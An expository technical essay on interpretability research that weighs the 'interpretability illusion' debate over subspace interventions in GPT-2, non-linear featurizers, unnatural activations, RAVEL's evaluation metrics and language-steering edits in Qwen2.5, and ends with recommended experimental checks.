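Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 small. They gave it sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on a signal about which name came first, and that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little to the task.

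They used DAS to train one direction inside that block and another in the residual stream just after it. Each swap was meant to make the model answer as if the two names had changed places. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name the swap removed. Values above 100% mean that the preference was reversed on average. The table also gives the share of answers that changed.

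| What they swapped | Feed-forward block: preference removed | Feed-forward block: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 124% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 4.2% | 141% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63.1% |

The block compresses 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation are disconnected from the block's output. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. Swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads made little difference.

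Testing on held-out sentences with new names, objects, places and templates did not expose the problem. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence about what the block has learned.

The same pattern appeared for facts in the larger GPT2-XL. Swapping along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, but the swap no longer worked without the direction's disconnected part. In layers 20 to 35, the weight-editing method ROME also had almost the same effect as an edit along one direction with a large disconnected part. This could explain why ROME can change a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

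### What the two sides disagree about

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they regard a swap that changes 4% of answers as a failed search rather than a misleading success. They also point out that the preference measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so three components with effects of this size could together change it.

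The experiment on facts has a clearer weakness. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training only had to find a direction that produced one particular answer. Wu and colleagues doubt that such a direction would work for any other fact.

They also argue that the test for illusions is faulty because it rejects the third hidden value in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap using only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, losing 80% of the effect. The same calculation for the illusory direction gives an output of 2.6, so the illusory direction scores as more faithful on this version of the test.

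This result depends on the length of the remaining part, which is only 0.45, whereas an ordinary subspace swap uses a direction of length one. Rescaling the remaining part to length one removes the loss, and the output becomes 5 for both directions, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The rescaled test doesn't separate the two directions because this network has a single output, which responds to only one direction. GPT-2's feed-forward block has 768 outputs, so the test is more informative there.

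The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the swap in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, and the swap in the block changed 4%. The groups disagree about which parts of a model an explanation should refer to. Makelov and colleagues treat feed-forward blocks and attention heads as meaningful units, and doubt that a block with no overall effect contains two useful signals that happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues see such directions as genuine facts about distributed representations. They note that natural activations usually vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so a faithful direction may have a disconnected part too. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in the copying network, since rotating the hidden values makes the illusory direction the faithful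 one.

A swap through a dormant route shows that later layers can be made to output "Japan" and "French" together, but not that the model stores country and language separately when nobody edits it.

### What the isolation test adds

Extending the copying network shows which illusory directions Iso would detect. Let the hidden values be (a, 0, a, b), where a and b are the values of attributes A and B. The answer for A is the third value plus twice the second. The answer for B is the fourth value plus c times the second, where c is a fixed weight. The base has a = 1 and b = 3, and the source has a = 5 and b = 7.

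Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two values gives (3, 2, 1, 3). The answer for A becomes 5, as it should, and the answer for B becomes 3 + 2c. If c is 1, B's answer changes from 3 to 5 and the edit fails the isolation test. If c is 0, B's answer stays at 3 and the edit passes both tests, although the unedited network never uses this route.

Iso therefore detects an illusory direction if the dormant part changes the model's answer to one of the researcher's prompts about another attribute. It misses the direction if the dormant part affects only the target attribute or attributes the researcher doesn't ask about.

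Training for isolation might favour such directions. In the two-direction model with overlapping directions, a swap that leaves B unchanged can fully change A only by using a difference in a third dimension that later layers ignore. The swap's variation comes mainly from a disconnected part, and its effect comes from a part that varies little. DAS can swap along a directly instead, but MDAS would be penalised for doing so. Splitting trained MDAS subspaces into effective and disconnected parts would show whether this happens in practice.

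MDAS has some protection because it edits the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend this because they found no direction there that all the later components of GPT-2 small ignored. They edited the last token of the prompt, where everything that earlier layers computed for that position must pass through the residual stream. The protection is weaker in RAVEL, which edits the entity's name, because attention in earlier layers may already have copied information from the name to later tokens.

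### Why a more flexible featurizer is not an easy way out

A more flexible featurizer might separate two attributes that linear swaps can't. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a perfect featurizer almost always exists if there is no limit on its flexibility. Finding one would therefore reveal nothing about the model.

The theorem concerns algorithms, meaning sets of variables that depend on each other in a fixed order. One example is an algorithm that stores each attribute of a city in its own variable. For any algorithm that solves the task, some invertible map of each layer makes swaps in the network give exactly the answers that the algorithm predicts. The proof relies on five assumptions:

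1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The unedited network solves the task.

Because every input has its own activation, the map can act as a lookup table. It identifies the input from its activation, puts the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and keeps the remaining information in others. After a swap, it returns an activation that leads to the required answer, even if the network never computes the variable.

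The main experiment with language models uses the same kind of sentence as the GPT-2 experiment, in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The target variable is the order of the two names. With an invertible neural network as the featurizer, swaps were almost perfectly accurate in randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer featurizer scored close to 100% throughout training, including before the first step. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's accuracy much more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may partly learn the task itself.

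The flexible featurizer failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data, so testing on new entities can expose a featurizer that has memorised its examples. Such testing did not expose the dormant route in GPT-2 small, which worked with new names.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to RAVEL. In the proof, the map can use all the activations in a layer, including those for the question. A RAVEL featurizer normally receives only the vector at "Paris", before the model has read the question. One edited vector must lead to "Japan" when the question is about the country and "French" when it is about the language. Iso enforces this, which makes a lookup table harder to build, though perhaps not impossible when the vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers.

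There is also little independent evidence that such attributes need a non-linear featurizer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly. But most searches have used linear methods, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. A gain in both Cause and Iso from a flexible featurizer is convincing only if the featurizer also works on new cities and fails on a randomly initialised model.

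### Activations that no text produces

Dormant routes and lookup tables can both involve activations that never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues distinguish between harmless and harmful activations of this kind. An unnatural activation is harmless for many purposes if later layers respond to it exactly as they would to a natural one. This can happen, for example, when those layers use only the sign of a value and the edit changes only its size.

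Their harmful example is a small network that outputs "class A" if the sum of three hidden units is positive. They add the average difference between the two classes to the activations of a class B input, and the output becomes A. For one of the two class B inputs, the edit leaves only one unit active, and that unit is zero for every natural input. When they move the edited activation to the nearest blend of natural class A activations, the output is no longer A, which shows that the edit worked only because it left the natural range.

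They then add a third class, C, and a value that represents the context. The edited input still gives A when this value is below 0.75, and C when it is between 0.75 and 1. The unedited network never gives C in that range. An edit to Paris could likewise pass on all of RAVEL's prompts and fail on a differently worded one, and no finite set of prompts can rule this out.

Distance from natural activations doesn't reliably identify the harmful edits, as Liu and Chen also found. In the copying network, all natural states have the form (x, 0, x). The faithful edit, which swaps the third value, gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest natural state. The illusory edit gives (3, 2, 1), which is closer, at 2.45.

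Keeping edits closer to natural activations may still be useful. Grant and colleagues add a loss that pulls the edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this loss a small weight brought edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. This version of the loss doesn't suit every RAVEL edit. For example, no city is in both Japan and Europe, so an edit intended to produce that combination has no natural activations to average.

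A second version treats each variable's subspace separately. For the country, it would need only cities in Japan. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial data with ten classes. It reduced the gap between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Edits trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Accuracy on those classes tended to be lower when the gap in training was larger, and the gap explained 73% of the variation in accuracy.

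### A gain in accuracy that changed the language

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example from ordinary use of a model. Its edits concern the language a model writes in, rather than the language of a city, and they weaken or amplify a subspace instead of swapping it. They are based on an idea from earlier work that weakening language-related activations in the middle layers and amplifying them near the output might improve reasoning in many languages.

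They tested 37 versions of the edit on school mathematics problems in eleven languages, using Qwen2.5-7B. A response passed their joint test only if it was correct and in the language of the problem.

| Edit | Correct | In the problem's language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 99.8 | 62.6 |
| Highest accuracy | 65.8 | 80.6 | 53.8 |
| Highest joint score | 64.5 | 99.3 | 64.2 |

The most accurate edit gained 3 points in accuracy but lost almost 9 points on the joint test. Twelve versions improved accuracy, but only three improved the joint score. The best of these gained 1.6 points, but Punglia and colleagues selected it on the same problems they used to test it, so the true gain may be smaller.

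Changing the prompt without editing activations produced a similar trade-off. Putting the worked examples and the answer cue in English raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered the share of responses in the problem's language by 65 points. This suggests that the activation edit may have raised accuracy by moving the model towards a language in which it solves problems more easily.

The trade-off was avoidable, at least in another model. When Punglia and colleagues gave GLM-Z1 the English examples and also told it to answer in the problem's language, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.6%, and the share of answers in the right language rose from 94.5% to 97.0%.

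The subspaces did not contain all the information about language either. After removing one completely, Punglia and colleagues trained a new classifier on what remained, and it still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. For one type of subspace, the accuracy of a classifier trained before the removal fell to 24–36% in three of the four models, so testing only that classifier would have greatly overstated how much language information had been removed.

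RAVEL could also use a joint score, which would count an edit as successful only if the target changed and all the other attributes stayed the same for the same pair of cities. We can infer little about this score from the published averages. For MDAS edits to the country of new cities, which score 65.6 on Cause and 82.7 on Iso, the joint score could be anywhere from 0 to 65.6, depending on whether the failures occur in the same pairs.

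### Checks that a careful study would add

Researchers should train on many different pairs and routinely test on unseen entities. An illusory direction can pass this test, so they should also repeat the swap after removing any disconnected part of the subspace, and train the same featurizer on a randomly initialised model for comparison.

To check whether an edit affects unlisted attributes, researchers could leave one attribute out of training, as suggested earlier, and also ask about facts that RAVEL doesn't cover. They should record changes in the probabilities as well as in the answers, because an edit may make a wrong answer much more likely without making it the top one. A different prompt could then be enough to change the answer.

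Free-form text would test whether the edit holds beyond one predicted token. A researcher could ask the edited model for a paragraph about Paris and check every statement in it. The model computes a new vector each time it writes "Paris", so the researcher would have to repeat the edit at each mention. Otherwise, if the model placed Paris in France again later in the paragraph, the reason might only be that the later mentions were unedited.

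To judge how far edited activations are from natural ones, Grant and colleagues use the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. They also suggest checking whether the edit activates units that are normally silent, and moving the edited activation back into the natural range to see if the effect survives. This last check could wrongly reject a good edit that places Paris in Japan, because no real city combines that country with Paris's language and continent. A fairer first test is to change Paris's country to Switzerland and keep its language and continent, since Geneva has that combination.
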